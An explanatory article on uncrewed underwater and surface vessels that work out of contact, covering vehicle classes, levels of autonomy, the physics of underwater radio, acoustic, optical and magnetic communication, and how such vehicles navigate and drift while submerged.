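# Uncrewed Underwater and Surface Vessels Operating with Little or No Communication

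## Vehicles that work out of contact, and the terms for them

Uncrewed vessels are boats, ships and small submarines that go to sea with nobody aboard. Oil companies inspect pipelines with them, and oceanographers measure the water's temperature and salt content. Navies use them to hunt mines and watch the seabed, and have begun to arm them. Germany sent remote-controlled explosive boats against British warships as early as the First World War. In the 1950s the US Office of Naval Research funded a University of Washington vehicle that operators commanded by sound. It could dive to 3,000 metres and run for four hours, and the university used it to collect ocean data until 1979.

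A person on a ship or ashore can control an uncrewed vessel only while signals get through. Signals mostly fail underwater, and on the surface they can stop without warning. Without contact, software has to do the helmsman's work by applying orders that people wrote before launch to what the sensors detect.

Writers in this field use its abbreviations loosely. An uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) is any underwater vehicle with no one aboard, whether or not a person steers it remotely. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is a UUV that carries out its mission without anyone steering it. An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship with no crew. "Boat" refers to small vessels and "ship" to those that can make ocean voyages. "Vehicle" alone usually means the underwater kind.

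Some writers define AUVs more narrowly. Furgolle (2026), in *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*, a study for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), reserves the term for vehicles that also adapt their behaviour to their surroundings. He acknowledges that this threshold is debatable and that many current AUVs do not meet it. The looser definition avoids the need to judge whether a given vehicle is adaptive enough to qualify.

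### Kinds of craft

Size settles most of what an underwater vehicle can do, because nearly all of them run on batteries and a bigger hull holds more battery. In 2004 the US Navy sorted its vehicles into four classes by weight, and Furgolle still uses them:

| Class | Weight | Example | Launched from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portable | up to 50 kg | REMUS 100 | a ship or boat |
| Light weight | about 250 kg | REMUS 600 | a ship |
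| Heavy weight | about 1,500 kg | Bluefin-21 | a ship or pier |
| Large and extra-large | 10 tons or more | Orca | a pier or a specialised ship |

Most survey vehicles are in the smaller classes. A typical one is shaped like a torpedo (the REMUS 600 is a little over 4 metres long) and runs parallel lines above the seabed while its sonar images the bottom. The US Navy has launched such vehicles from submarines and surface ships since the 1990s to scout the undersea battlefield, according to The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site. One of them, the Razorback, has gone on fleet deployments since fiscal year 2021, in waters too deep, too shallow or too dangerous for a crewed submarine.

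A glider does not need a propeller. It makes itself slightly heavier or lighter than the surrounding water so that it sinks or rises, and its wings turn part of that vertical motion into forward motion. It moves slowly and uses very little power, which suits scientists who want temperature readings over weeks. Furgolle puts the price of a commercial glider at a few thousand euros and that of a military one at about 250,000.

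Extra-large vehicles are at the other end, and they get most of the money and headlines. The US Navy has Orca. The defence company Anduril makes the Dive-XL and used the same technology to develop Ghost Shark for the Australian navy. Fletcher (2026), in *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel*, reports that the Dive-XL has a range of more than 2,000 nautical miles (3,700 km) on electric power alone and room for three payload modules. A payload can be a set of smaller vehicles. The Dive-XL fits into a commercial freight container, so a truck or train can take it to the coast. China has even larger uncrewed submarines, more than 40 metres long.

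The best-known surface craft are small attack boats, above all Ukraine's Magura, which is fast, carries explosives and costs between 250,000 and 500,000 euros. The Saildrone, a research boat powered by wind and sun, sailed about 20,000 km around Antarctica in seven months in 2019. Work on ocean-going crewless ships dates back to Sea Hunter, a US prototype from 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) describes the planned American ships as about the size of a large patrol craft. They would sail straight from the pier, carry weapons or sensors, and operate alongside crewed warships.

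### Steering, supervising, and leaving it to the plan

"Uncrewed" means only that nobody is aboard. There are broadly three possibilities for who or what controls the vessel from minute to minute.

The clearest example of an uncrewed vehicle steered by a person is the remotely operated vehicle (ROV), which oil companies have used since the 1970s on offshore fields too deep for divers. A cable carries video from the vehicle up to a ship and a pilot's commands for every movement back down, so work stops if the cable breaks.

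A person can supervise a vehicle that steers itself. The Saildrone holds its own course and trims its own sail between points on a chart. People ashore set those points, monitor the boat's position, and can change the points at any time.

People can also load a plan before launch and leave the vessel to follow it. A glider on a pre-planned mission dives, climbs and measures for as long as the plan runs, with only a limited ability to change its behaviour if the water is not as expected. The mission plan is everything that people load before launch: the goals, routes, limits and default behaviours. A default behaviour is what the vessel will do when a stated condition arises and no order arrives. It can be as simple as "if the battery falls below 30 per cent, turn for home".

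One vehicle can pass through all of these in a single day. A crew may steer it clear of the ship by hand and watch it for the first hour through an acoustic modem, which sends and receives data as sound. Once it moves out of range, it has only its plan to follow. Supervision underwater is limited even within range. On-board computers can now find an object by sonar, classify it and report it, but Furgolle describes those reports as short text messages, because the acoustic channel can carry little else.

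A vehicle also doesn't need much intelligence to be left to follow its plan. Furgolle separates endurance, the ability to operate for a long time without resupply, from mission autonomy, the ability to carry out a task without outside data or instructions. A vehicle that follows a fixed line for a month has high endurance but hardly any mission autonomy. Company brochures tend to blur the two, and headlines often use "autonomous" for vehicles that can travel a long way.

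The word "drone" causes the opposite confusion, because it makes people picture a machine hunting on its own. The Magura is a remotely operated boat that a person steers over a radio or satellite connection for most of its run. Many of the air and land drones in the same war are also under a pilot's control or supervision. The Magura's record is therefore good evidence of what remote control can do, but much weaker evidence of how a vessel performs after losing its connection.

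### Planned silence and lost link

The link is the channel through which people receive a vessel's reports and send it orders. Underwater vehicles normally have no link, because seawater absorbs radio and the workarounds (a mast, a floating buoy, an antenna towed near the surface) take up space and power that small vehicles do not have. Navies also want underwater vehicles to stay hidden, and a vehicle that comes up to communicate is easier to detect. Planners therefore assume that the vehicle will be on its own for hours or days, and they agree beforehand on when it should next make contact.

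A surface vessel's antenna is always in the air, so if the vessel goes quiet, something has usually gone wrong. An enemy may be jamming the signal, the vessel may have gone beyond radio range, the equipment may have broken, or the ship controlling it may have sunk. Lost link is the state of a vessel that should be in contact but no longer is.

A crewless ship may also be silent on purpose, as a submarine is, if a commander orders it not to transmit so that nobody can locate it by its signals. An underwater vehicle can suffer lost link too, when the agreed time for contact passes and no message arrives.

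Loss of signal can trigger a boat's default behaviour, so that after a set number of seconds without a signal it slows down, turns back or carries on. That rule would be useless underwater, because every dive would set it off. An underwater vehicle's trigger has to be a clock, a battery reading or a fault that its own sensors can detect.

Planned silence also makes failures harder for operators to detect. An operator who loses a boat's signal knows at once that there is a problem, though perhaps not which one. But if a vehicle dives on Monday and is due to call on Thursday, its operator can't tell before Thursday whether it is working perfectly or flooded an hour after launch.

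### How far autonomy has come

In January 2026 Furgolle judged that the technology for fully autonomous military operations underwater was still "at an embryonic stage". Most AUVs, he wrote, still follow a program and react to their surroundings within set limits. He expected that to change only if AI proved able to combine and interpret sensor data in water that is opaque and never uniform. Navigation, battery life, object recognition and communication were improving at different speeds, and full autonomy needs all four together. Many of the extra-large vehicles navies had unveiled were demonstrators or in early tests. The main military jobs were still surveillance and mine work.

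He defines absolute autonomy as a vehicle's ability to handle complex missions as well as a human crew would, inside a force of other such vehicles. A vehicle can fall far short of this high standard and still be useful.

Ghost Shark has advanced the most since then. At the start of the year, Marine Technology Magazine (2026) suggested that 2026 might be the first year in which an extra-large AUV formally took up an operational role, probably in fleet exercises before any routine tasking. In October, Australia's Defence Ministers reported in *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026) that the factory, less than a year old, was delivering vehicles to the navy at an increasing rate. They also showed payloads the vehicles might carry, including sea mines, supply caches and aerial drones, and sent some of them to an exercise off San Diego with the United States and Britain. In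 *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time*, Newdick and Rogoway (2026) examined in detail a video from the same week that shows a 12-tube drone launcher and two masts that the vehicle can raise. In late November, Shephard's *Could the Royal Navy’s Type 93 programme follow the Ghost Shark playbook?* treated the move from prototype to production as a model for Britain.

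The US Navy's plans are less settled. Government auditors have questioned whether Orca will ever become a regular Navy programme, and a draft Navy plan that surfaced in late 2025 proposed cancelling it or redirecting its funding. Marine Technology Magazine expects it to end up mainly as a testbed. As a hedge, the Pentagon set up a competition called CAMP for an extra-large vehicle that is nearly ready for sale. In March 2026 it picked the Dive-XL, with an extended demonstration due within four months of the contract. A second CAMP team was still working on concepts and trade-offs in the summer, with a design due by the end of September, according to Marine Technology News' *KONGSBERG, Oceaneering to Support Autonomous Defense Combat Program for XLUUV* (2026). Funding is not the obstacle, as GAO, the US government's audit office, reports that the Navy plans to spend billions on the underlying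 technology for robotic and autonomous systems.

The most telling case came to light when Iran captured a Dive-LD, a smaller Anduril vehicle, in September 2026. Binnie, in *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV*, quotes the company's founder, Palmer Luckey, as saying that this one vehicle had worked in the Middle East for months and supported American forces for thousands of hours. Luckey was defending his product on social media after losing one, so the figure deserves some caution. But the capture confirms that the vehicle was in the region. So AUVs are doing military work in dangerous water for long periods.

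This probably does not overturn Furgolle's judgement. A vehicle that follows a program and reacts within set limits can patrol for months, and neither Luckey nor the Australian ministers described a vehicle that replanned a complex mission by itself. Developments in 2026 do show that navies have sent vehicles out of contact without waiting for full autonomy.

### A ten-day mission

As an example, a vehicle might survey a patch of seabed 240 nautical miles (444 km) from its launch point. At 4 knots (nautical miles an hour), the trip out takes two and a half days. The vehicle then surveys for five days at the same speed, covering 480 nautical miles, and takes another two and a half days to return. The whole mission lasts ten days and covers about 960 nautical miles. If the survey lines are 200 metres apart, the vehicle surveys roughly 180 square kilometres, equal to a square a little over 13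 km on a side.

Four knots is below the 5 to 10 knots that Furgolle gives as the usual cruising range. But Anduril reported in March 2026 that its vehicles had covered 42,355 km in 6,752 hours of missions, an average of 3.4 knots. Going slowly saves battery, because the energy needed to push a hull through a mile of water rises with roughly the square of its speed. A trip at 8 knots would take about four times as much battery for propulsion as the same trip at 4 knots.

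The distance is ambitious but plausible. It is less than half the advertised range of the Dive-XL, but the example mission lasts 240 hours, and the record single voyage Anduril announced for a vehicle of this class lasted 100 hours. The company's next goal at the time was 1,000 nautical miles without surfacing.

Midway through the survey, the vehicle is two and a half days from its launch point at its most economical speed, so small errors in the plan have time to grow. For instance, a steady one-knot current against it on the way out would stretch the 60-hour leg to 80 hours, and the people who launched it would not find out until it next made contact.

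## Why a submerged vehicle is hard to reach

Operators cannot contact a submerged vehicle by radio. Seawater conducts electricity, so a radio wave passing through it sets up electric currents and soon loses its energy as heat. Sound travels much farther, so nearly every submerged vehicle that communicates uses it, although sound is slow and carries little data. Light and magnetic fields can carry much more data, but only over short distances.

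### Radio

The usual measure of the loss is the skin depth, the distance over which a wave's amplitude falls to 1/e (about 37 per cent) of what it was. For seawater it is

δ = 1/√(πfμσ)

where f is the frequency in hertz, μ is the water's magnetic permeability (4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre) and σ is its conductivity, typically about 4 siemens per metre. With those values, δ comes to about 252/√f metres. Every skin depth costs 8.7 decibels (dB). Decibels are logarithmic, so 10 dB is a factor of ten in power and 20 dB a factor of a hundred.

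| Frequency | Skin depth | Loss through 20 m of seawater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 76 Hz | 29 m | 6 dB |
| 10 kHz | 2.5 m | 69 dB |
| 1 MHz | 0.25 m | 690 dB |

A loss of 6 dB leaves a quarter of the power, and a loss of 69 dB leaves about one part in eight million. A sensitive receiver can still use a signal after a 69 dB loss if it started out strong enough, but a 690 dB loss leaves nothing detectable. Satellite links use frequencies more than a thousand times higher again, so a few centimetres of water over the antenna will block them.

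Low frequencies require a large transmitter. A radio wave at 76 Hz is about 3,900 km long in air, and one at 10 kHz is 30 km long. An antenna radiates well only if its length is a fair fraction of the wavelength, so the antennas for reaching submerged craft are from several kilometres to several thousand kilometres long, according to Furgolle. The 76 Hz system that the US Navy ran from Wisconsin and Michigan between 1989 and 2004 could send only short coded messages. In an earlier trial, a submerged submarine in the North Atlantic received a 76 Hz signal at 0.03 bits per second. At that rate, a 32-byte message would take two hours and 22 minutes.

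Very low frequency (VLF) radio, from 3 to 30 kHz, is the working compromise. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Introduction to HF and Lower Frequencies* gives its reach as several metres below the surface, while Furgolle gives a few tens of metres. Both are plausible, because the depth depends on the signal's strength when it arrives and on its frequency (the skin depth is 4.6 m at 3 kHz and 1.5 m at 30 kHz). Even a VLF antenna is usually much shorter than the wavelength, so it works only in a narrow band around one frequency, which limits the data rate. The American submarine broadcast described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Very Low Frequency (VLF)*, an older page, ran at 50 baud, or roughly 50 bits per second.

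These broadcasts are one-way. A submarine can receive them with a small, inefficient antenna because atmospheric radio noise limits reception, and a poor antenna weakens that noise as much as the signal. Transmitting takes a long antenna and a lot of power, and neither fits on a submarine, let alone a vehicle four metres long. A shore station can therefore send an order to a vehicle that comes up to within a few metres of the surface, but it gets no confirmation. Small antennas are more promising over short distances, and the US Navy laboratory SSC Pacific has tested VLF data links in the ocean with commercial transceivers and with its own cheap loop antennas.

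### Sound: loss and delay

Sound weakens with distance for two reasons. The energy spreads over an ever larger sphere, which costs 20 log₁₀(r) dB at r metres, or 60 dB at 1 km and 80 dB at 10 km. (In shallow water the surface and seabed confine the sound, and the loss grows more slowly.) The water also absorbs some of the sound. For quick estimates engineers still use a formula that William Thorp fitted to ocean measurements in the 1960s:

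α = 0.11f²/(1 + f²) + 44f²/(4100 + f²) + 0.000275f² + 0.003

Here f is in kilohertz and α is in dB per kilometre. Most of the absorption comes from dissolved salts. A passing pressure wave disturbs the chemical balance of boric acid (the first term) and magnesium sulphate (the second), and energy turns to heat as the balance recovers. The third term is the absorption caused by the water's viscosity.

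| Frequency | Absorption per km | Total loss at 1 km | Total loss at 10 km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 kHz | 0.07 dB | 60 dB | 81 dB |
| 10 kHz | 1.2 dB | 61 dB | 92 dB |
| 50 kHz | 17 dB | 77 dB | 255 dB |

All three frequencies are usable at 1 km. At 10 km, the 50 kHz signal has lost 163 dB more than the 10 kHz signal, and no transmitter can compensate for that difference.

Sound travels at about 1,500 metres a second in seawater, so a message takes 6.7 seconds to cover 10 km and a round trip takes over 13. A vehicle moving at 4 knots travels 27 metres in that time, so an operator 10 km away cannot steer it around a rock by hand, even with a perfect signal.

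Real delays are longer than the travel time alone. In a sea trial in November 2025, Cosimo, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, measured a delay of about 1.5 seconds between two vehicles that had dived 960 metres apart. Travel accounts for 0.64 seconds. Apart from any drift, the rest must have gone on sending the packet and processing inside the vehicles.

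### Echoes, motion and bending

Sound from a modem reaches the receiver directly and also as echoes that have bounced off the surface, the seabed, or both, sometimes several times. This is called multipath. *E2E-WAVE* (2026), a study of sending video by sound, tested its method on channels recorded at sea, in which the echoes spread over 100 to 130 milliseconds. An echo that arrives 100 milliseconds late has travelled 150 metres further than the direct sound. If the modem sends 5,000 symbols a second (a symbol is one element of the signal, carrying a bit or two), that echo overlaps the direct sound of the symbol sent 500 places later.

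Motion also distorts the signal, compressing it when sender and receiver approach each other and stretching it when they separate. The size of this Doppler shift, as a fraction of the signal's frequency, is the relative speed divided by the speed of the wave. *LLM-Enhanced Space-Air-Ground-Sea Integrated Networks* (2025) calculates that, for a typical modem at a relative speed of 1.5 metres a second, a 12 kHz tone shifts by 12 Hz, or one part in a thousand. Radio in air would shift by one part in 200 million at the same speed.

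Even a Doppler shift of one part in a thousand adds up over a transmission. *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (2026) includes recordings from a 2010 experiment off Rhode Island, in which a transmitter moved at up to 1.5 metres a second and sent about 5,000 symbols a second for a minute at a time. After a minute at full speed, the transmitter would have moved 90 metres and the signal would have slipped by 300 symbols. The receiver has to track that slip continuously while also correcting for echoes.

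Sound also bends as it travels, towards water in which it moves more slowly. Its speed depends on temperature, salinity and pressure. If the water cools by 1°C for every 30 metres of depth, sound slows by roughly 3 metres a second over each 30 metres. A ray that sets out level will then bend down by 33 metres in its first kilometre and by 300 metres in its first three. A vehicle near the surface a few kilometres away may be in a shadow zone, where almost none of the sound arrives. Around the depth where sound travels slowest, rays that stray above or below bend back, so the layer acts as a duct.

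Cosimo and colleagues tried to use such a duct off La Spezia, in water about 108 metres deep. One vehicle sent 100 packets of 64 bytes to another at arbitrary depths. The second vehicle then dived to 40 metres with a probe and found that sound was slowest at about 14 metres. It commanded the sender to move to that depth, where the sender transmitted another 100 packets.

| Distance | Packets that arrived, arbitrary depths | Packets that arrived, "optimal" depth |
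| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 m | 98 | 59 |
| 265 m | 78 | 35 |
| 960 m | 9 | 15 |
| 1,030 m | 15 | 17 |

The gains at around 1 km, which the paper reports as measurable, are small enough to be luck, and the losses at shorter range, which it reports as a negligible difference, are large. A simulation of the same water had predicted that the better depth would cut lost packets by more than 95 per cent at 1 km, but the reduction at sea was far smaller.

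The more useful result is that the link performed badly at 1 km at every depth. The modems worked between 18 and 34 kHz at a source level of 187 dB. Spreading and absorption should have reduced the signal by about 67 dB, leaving it well above the noise of a calm sea. The packet losses were therefore probably due more to echoes, bending of the sound and the modems themselves than to weakening over distance. The team had mounted the transducers (which turn electricity into sound) horizontally, and the signal was strongest when the vehicles were stern to stern and weakest when they were bow to bow. The team did not control for heading, or for drift after the vehicles dived.

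### Range against data rate

The highest data rate a channel can carry without errors is B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the width of the frequency band and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Distance reduces B because only low frequencies travel far, and little bandwidth is available at low frequencies. It also reduces S/N because the signal weakens as it travels.

In the Rhode Island channel, for example, the band is 5 kHz wide and centred on 13 kHz, and the distances are 3 to 7 km. The signal is about 15 dB weaker at 7 km than at 3 km if the sound spreads spherically. If the signal is ten times stronger than the noise at 3 km, the maximum data rate is 17 kbit/s there and 2 kbit/s at 7 km. A real modem achieves less, since the formula ignores echoes and Doppler effects.

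The modem in *An Asynchronous Triggered MAC Protocol for Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2026), which its developers used in lake and coastal trials, has an effective rate of 1,000 bit/s and stays stable out to 5.5 km. The modems in *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks?* (2026) send 100 bit/s at 30 watts and must wait around 5 seconds between transmissions. *Above and Below* (2026) cites commercial modems rated at up to 62.5 kbit/s, but that maximum almost certainly applies to short distances, because such a high rate needs a wide band at frequencies that seawater absorbs quickly.

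### Light and magnetic fields

Talebi, Mahmud and colleagues (2024), in *BlueME*, compared the main underwater channels by order of magnitude:

| Channel | Range | Data rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 100 m to 100 km | 10 bit/s to 10 kbit/s |
| Light | 10 to 100 m | 1 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s |
| Magnetic induction | 1 to 100 m | 100 kbit/s to 1 Mbit/s |
| Ordinary radio | 1 to 10 m | 100 kbit/s to 1 Mbit/s |
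| Magnetoelectric | 10 m to 1 km | 1 to 100 kbit/s |

Optical links are by far the fastest. The commercial system BlueComm sends 20 Mbit/s over up to 200 metres. But the two ends have to point at each other, and cloudy water or a film of algae on the lens can ruin the connection. A vehicle might use light to send its data to a seabed station once it arrives, but it can't use light to contact a distant operator.

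Magnetic induction works like a transformer with its two coils pulled apart. A changing current in one coil produces a magnetic field that drives a current in the other. Mud and murky water don't affect it, but the field weakens steeply, roughly as the cube of the distance, and the coils are heavy and must be aligned.

The magnetoelectric antenna is newer and has attracted the boldest claims. It is a stack of thin plates made of two materials. One changes shape in a magnetic field, which strains the other and makes it produce a voltage. Applying a voltage makes the plates vibrate and produce a magnetic field, so the antenna can also transmit. Because the resonance is mechanical, a strip under 5 cm long can operate at about 35 kHz, where a conventional antenna would be very long or very inefficient. Talebi and colleagues built arrays of 15 strips, and off the Florida coast their receiver detected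 the transmitter, which used about 10 watts, from 730 metres away.

At 36 kHz the skin depth in the test water was about 1.2 metres, so a signal that went straight through 730 metres of it would have lost more than 5,000 dB. The signal must have taken another route, and the team suspects that it ran along the surface or the seabed. That fits the measurements, in which the signal was 15 dB stronger at 80 metres than at 50. The transmitter hung 3 metres below the surface in water 8 to 11 metres deep, so there is no reason to expect the same range between two vehicles 300 metres deep in mid-ocean.

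The ocean test also involved no messages. The transmitter swept through a range of tones, the receiver measured their strength, and the team calculated data rates from those measurements. Later accounts state the result more strongly. *NemeSys* (Abdullah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) credits the antenna with demonstrating up to 36 kbit/s over 730 metres, and the University of Florida's *A new frontier for marine robot communication* (2026) describes the test as communication over more than 700 metres. As far as these papers show, nobody has published a test in which this method carried data that far in the sea. If the method does work, a few kilobits a second at shallow depth with no echoes would be very useful.

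### One sonar image and one status message

A one-megabyte sonar image is 8 million bits, while a 32-byte status message, enough for position, depth, battery level and a fault code, is 256 bits.

| Link | Status message | Sonar image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acoustic, 100 bit/s | 2.6 seconds | 22 hours |
| Acoustic, 1 kbit/s | 0.26 seconds | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Acoustic, 62.5 kbit/s | under 0.01 seconds | 2 minutes 8 seconds |
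| Optical, 20 Mbit/s | under 0.001 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

These times leave out overhead. The 1,000 bit/s modem sends at most 200 bytes per packet, and a 0.3-second preamble precedes each packet so that the receiver can lock on. The image needs 5,000 packets and takes 2 hours 38 minutes to send, even if none is lost. If the sender waited for an acknowledgement after each packet, the sound's round-trip travel time alone would raise the total to nearly 13 hours at a range of 5.5 km.

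The vehicle is also moving. At 4 knots it would travel 16 km, three times the modem's stable range, in 2 hours 13 minutes, so it would have to circle near the receiver and keep the channel busy for every other vehicle in the area. Sending the image at 100 bit/s and 30 watts would use about 670 watt-hours, more than half the battery capacity of the 29-kilogram vehicles in the La Spezia trial. Vehicles therefore normally store their images and deliver them at the surface or after recovery.

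The alternative is to send less data. *Above and Below* reduces sonar images to the patches that contain strong echoes, which is enough for robots to match their maps. The traffic averages between 0.95 and 3.38 kbit/s, depending on the site. A 62.5 kbit/s link can easily carry that, but a 1 kbit/s link would be enough for only one of the three sites. Orders can be even smaller. Abdullah and colleagues fit a new search pattern, with settings such as speed and depth, into a 100-bit packet that includes error correction.

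Khalil, Jehangir and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things*, survey schemes that go further and send only a conclusion, such as the type of defect in a pipe, its location and a confidence score. They warn that the discarded detail may matter later for a different task. Software that rebuilds a picture from a description can also fill in plausible but wrong details. Sending only a conclusion is a serious drawback when a person ashore has to decide whether an object is a mine, because the vehicle's classification is the only evidence they receive.

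### Transmitting reveals the sender

A modem sends sound in most directions, and anyone within range who has a hydrophone can pick it up. A hostile listener only has to notice the unexpected sound, which is easier than receiving the message with nearly every bit correct. The preamble makes the signal easier to notice because it is designed to be recognised.

In the La Spezia trial, most packets failed at 1 km. At 5 km the same modem would still produce about 80 dB, close to the total noise of a calm sea across the modem's band, and a navy with a long hydrophone array can detect signals weaker than the noise. A vehicle can therefore be too far away to communicate but close enough to detect. One array gives the direction of the sound, two separate arrays give a position, and a series of transmissions gives a course. The Italian team unintentionally demonstrated the simplest form of interception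 when an operator on the support ship followed the vehicles' traffic through a modem on a surface buoy.

The risk of detection depends heavily on how long the vehicle transmits. A status message takes half a second of sound, including the preamble, and the vehicle can send it at an unpredictable moment and then change course. An image takes hours to send. Lower frequencies carry further, which also lets unintended listeners hear the vehicle from further away.

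A vehicle does not reveal itself by receiving a signal, which is the one real advantage of a one-way VLF broadcast. A narrow beam of light is hard to intercept unless someone is nearly in its path. The risk of interception is harder to judge for magnetic links. *On the Vulnerability of Underwater Magnetic Induction Communication* (2025) studied eavesdropping on them with simulations and experiments, but the experiments took place in air because there was no controlled underwater set-up, so its figures may differ somewhat in salt water.

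### What better modems can change

Better modems cannot change the conductivity of seawater, the speed of sound in it or how strongly it absorbs a given frequency. A designer can only choose the frequency and accept the resulting range. A question and answer over 10 km will still take about 13 seconds, because sound takes that long to travel there and back.

Engineers can still narrow the gap between that ceiling and the rate a modem achieves, mostly through better processing. Receivers have become better at separating echoes and tracking Doppler shifts, and libraries of recorded channels let developers test new methods repeatedly on the same stretch of sea. *E2E-WAVE*, for example, trains the transmitted signal and the receiver together to carry video over channels with a raw capacity, in its set-up, of 2.3 to 4.6 kbit/s before error correction. Its tests used recordings, and the difference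 between simulated and sea results at La Spezia is a reason to wait for a trial in the water before relying on its results.

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 include 100 bit/s from one research modem and 1,000 bit/s at 5.5 km from another, while the fastest commercial modems are rated at 62.5 kbit/s. Within a few hundred metres, better equipment has made it practical to send compressed sonar data as the vehicle collects it, but over several kilometres only short messages are still realistic. The vehicle in the ten-day example surveys 444 km from its launch point, more than four times the longest acoustic range in Talebi and colleagues' comparison. While it stays submerged there, it can exchange messages only with a ship, buoy or other vehicle placed nearby.

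## How a vessel keeps track of its position out of contact

A submerged vehicle loses contact with navigation satellites as well as its operators, so it has to estimate its own position. Every geographic order in its mission plan depends on that estimate, including orders to turn back at the edge of its permitted area or go to a meeting place. If the estimate is off by 2 km, the vehicle may spend a day 2 km outside its area while its records show it inside.

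Depth is much easier to track than horizontal position. A pressure sensor measures it accurately and hardly drifts, according to the review *AI-Aided Advancements in Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Navigation* (Damari, Yampolsky and colleagues, 2026). A vehicle can therefore keep to a depth limit for a whole mission, and the position errors that matter are horizontal.

### Dead reckoning and inertial sensors

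The oldest method is dead reckoning. The software starts from the last known position and estimates how far the vehicle has moved along its heading by multiplying speed by time. A vehicle that steers due east at 2 metres a second for an hour should be 7.2 km further east.

The simplest way to estimate speed is from how fast the propeller turns. For the British research vehicle Autosub Long Range, Salavasidis, Munafò and colleagues, in *Terrain-Aided Navigation for Long-Range AUVs in Dynamic Under-Mapped Environments*, multiply revolutions per minute by 0.00742 to get metres per second, so 94 revolutions a minute means 0.7 metres a second. This is speed through the water, so a current of 0.1 metres a second causes an error of 360 metres every hour. Heading errors add to this. A compass that is one degree off puts the vehicle nearly 8 km to one side after the 444 km outward leg of the ten-day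 example.

Inertial navigation measures the vehicle's motion with onboard sensors. Accelerometers sense changes in speed, gyroscopes sense turns, and a computer adds up the accelerations once to get speed and again to get position. This also adds up any accelerometer error twice, so a constant error of one thousandth of gravity puts the position out by 18 metres after a minute and by more than a kilometre after ten. Better sensors slow the growth of this error, but Damari and colleagues consider inertial navigation unsuitable on its own for long missions.

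Good gyroscopes can also find north by sensing the Earth's rotation, though this works less well near the poles. In *Terrain-Aided Navigation with Coarse Maps*, largely the same British team simulated a 3,200 km voyage under the Arctic ice. The final error reached 420 km with a gyrocompass and 2,400 km with a magnetic compass. Currents alone accounted for about 40 km. The team simulated the worst plausible case, so errors on a real voyage should be smaller. The gyrocompass draws about 18 watts, which would cut the vehicle's range from over 6,000 km to about 3,600 km.

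### Measuring speed over the seabed

Most survey vehicles correct their inertial sensors with a Doppler velocity log. It sends several beams of sound down at the seabed and measures how far the pitch of each echo has shifted. Each beam gives the speed along its own direction, and three beams are enough to work out the full velocity. Because the log measures speed over the ground, its readings already include the effect of any current. Its small errors still add up, but only in proportion to distance travelled. A log that reads 0.1 per cent too fast adds a metre of error per kilometre.

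The log works only within range of the seabed, about 180 metres for the Autosub's log. It can also lose the echo over soft mud or steep slopes. Some logs can instead measure speed relative to particles drifting in the water, but this again leaves the current unmeasured, and clear deep water may contain too few particles.

Three Autosub missions in the Southern Ocean in 2017 show how much it matters whether the log can detect the seabed. The vehicle followed the bottom at a height of 90 metres while a research ship tracked it by sound. Salavasidis and colleagues later recalculated each route from propeller speed, as if the log had never detected the seabed.

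| Distance | Water depth at the dive | Error with the log | Error from propeller speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 61 km | 3,483 m | 1.1 km (2.1%) | 2.9 km (5.7%) |
| 116 km | 478 m | 0.3 km (0.27%) | 33 km (28.4%) |
| 194 km | 1,136 m | 1.2 km (0.6%) | 41 km (21.4%) |

The percentages refer to the distance covered up to the ship's last measurement. Currents in the area can exceed 0.6 metres a second, almost as fast as the vehicle moves, which explains the figures in the right-hand column. The same current would cause a smaller position error per kilometre for a vehicle travelling at 4 knots, because the vehicle would cover each kilometre in a third of the time.

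Even with the log, the error as a share of distance travelled varied eightfold between missions. It was smallest when the vehicle dived in the shallowest water and largest in the deepest. On the longest mission, most of the error built up while the vehicle was sinking or climbing with the seabed out of range. The time a vehicle spends out of range of the seabed may therefore matter more than the distance it travels, although a percentage of distance is a convenient summary.

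In *Learning-Based System Identification for DVL-Constrained AUV Localization*, Zhou, Gezer and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on about 25 minutes of data to predict a vehicle's speed from its thruster commands, battery readings and motion sensors. The networks were more accurate than the Doppler log in the two test runs with stronger currents and less accurate in the third. This is odd because the log can measure the effect of a current and the networks have no sensor for it. The runs were only 140 to 285 metres long, and the team made its reference track by adjusting the log's own track to match satellite fixes. The networks look more useful for filling in when the log cannot detect the seabed than for replacing the log.

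### How far good and cheap systems drift

*Smashing AUV records, HUGIN Endurance completes a multi-week fully autonomous mission*, an announcement by the Norwegian manufacturer Kongsberg, gives the lowest published drift on a long voyage. The 8-ton vehicle got its last position fix from a seabed transponder ten hours into the dive, travelled 1,200 nautical miles (2,222 km) in all, and finished with an error of about 0.02 per cent of that distance, or some 440 metres. The Tethys, a long-range research vehicle from California, is nearer the high end, at 3 to 4 per cent according to *A Deep Learning Approach To Dead-Reckoning Navigation For Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2021).

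| System | Error as a share of distance | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HUGIN Endurance, multi-week mission | about 0.02% | Kongsberg |
| High-grade inertial sensors, log always on the seabed | under 0.05% | Salavasidis and colleagues |
| Typical survey vehicle with speed over the ground | 0.1–2% | Salavasidis and colleagues |
| Tethys, with log and occasional satellite fixes | 3–4% | *A Deep Learning Approach To Dead-Reckoning Navigation For Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* |
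| Small vehicle with inexpensive sensors | 5–10% (about 100 m an hour) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Propeller speed only, strong currents | 21–28% | Salavasidis and colleagues |

These figures are not strictly comparable. Kongsberg gives the error at the end of the mission, while Zhou and colleagues use the largest error at any point, because errors can cancel when a vehicle retraces its path. For example, a compass error that pushes a vehicle north on the way east pushes it south on the way back. The HUGIN may therefore have been further off midway than at the end. Better navigation systems also cost more, and many long-range vehicles can't spare the extra power they use.

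### Corrections from outside

All these methods build on the previous estimate, so the error keeps growing until something independent corrects it.

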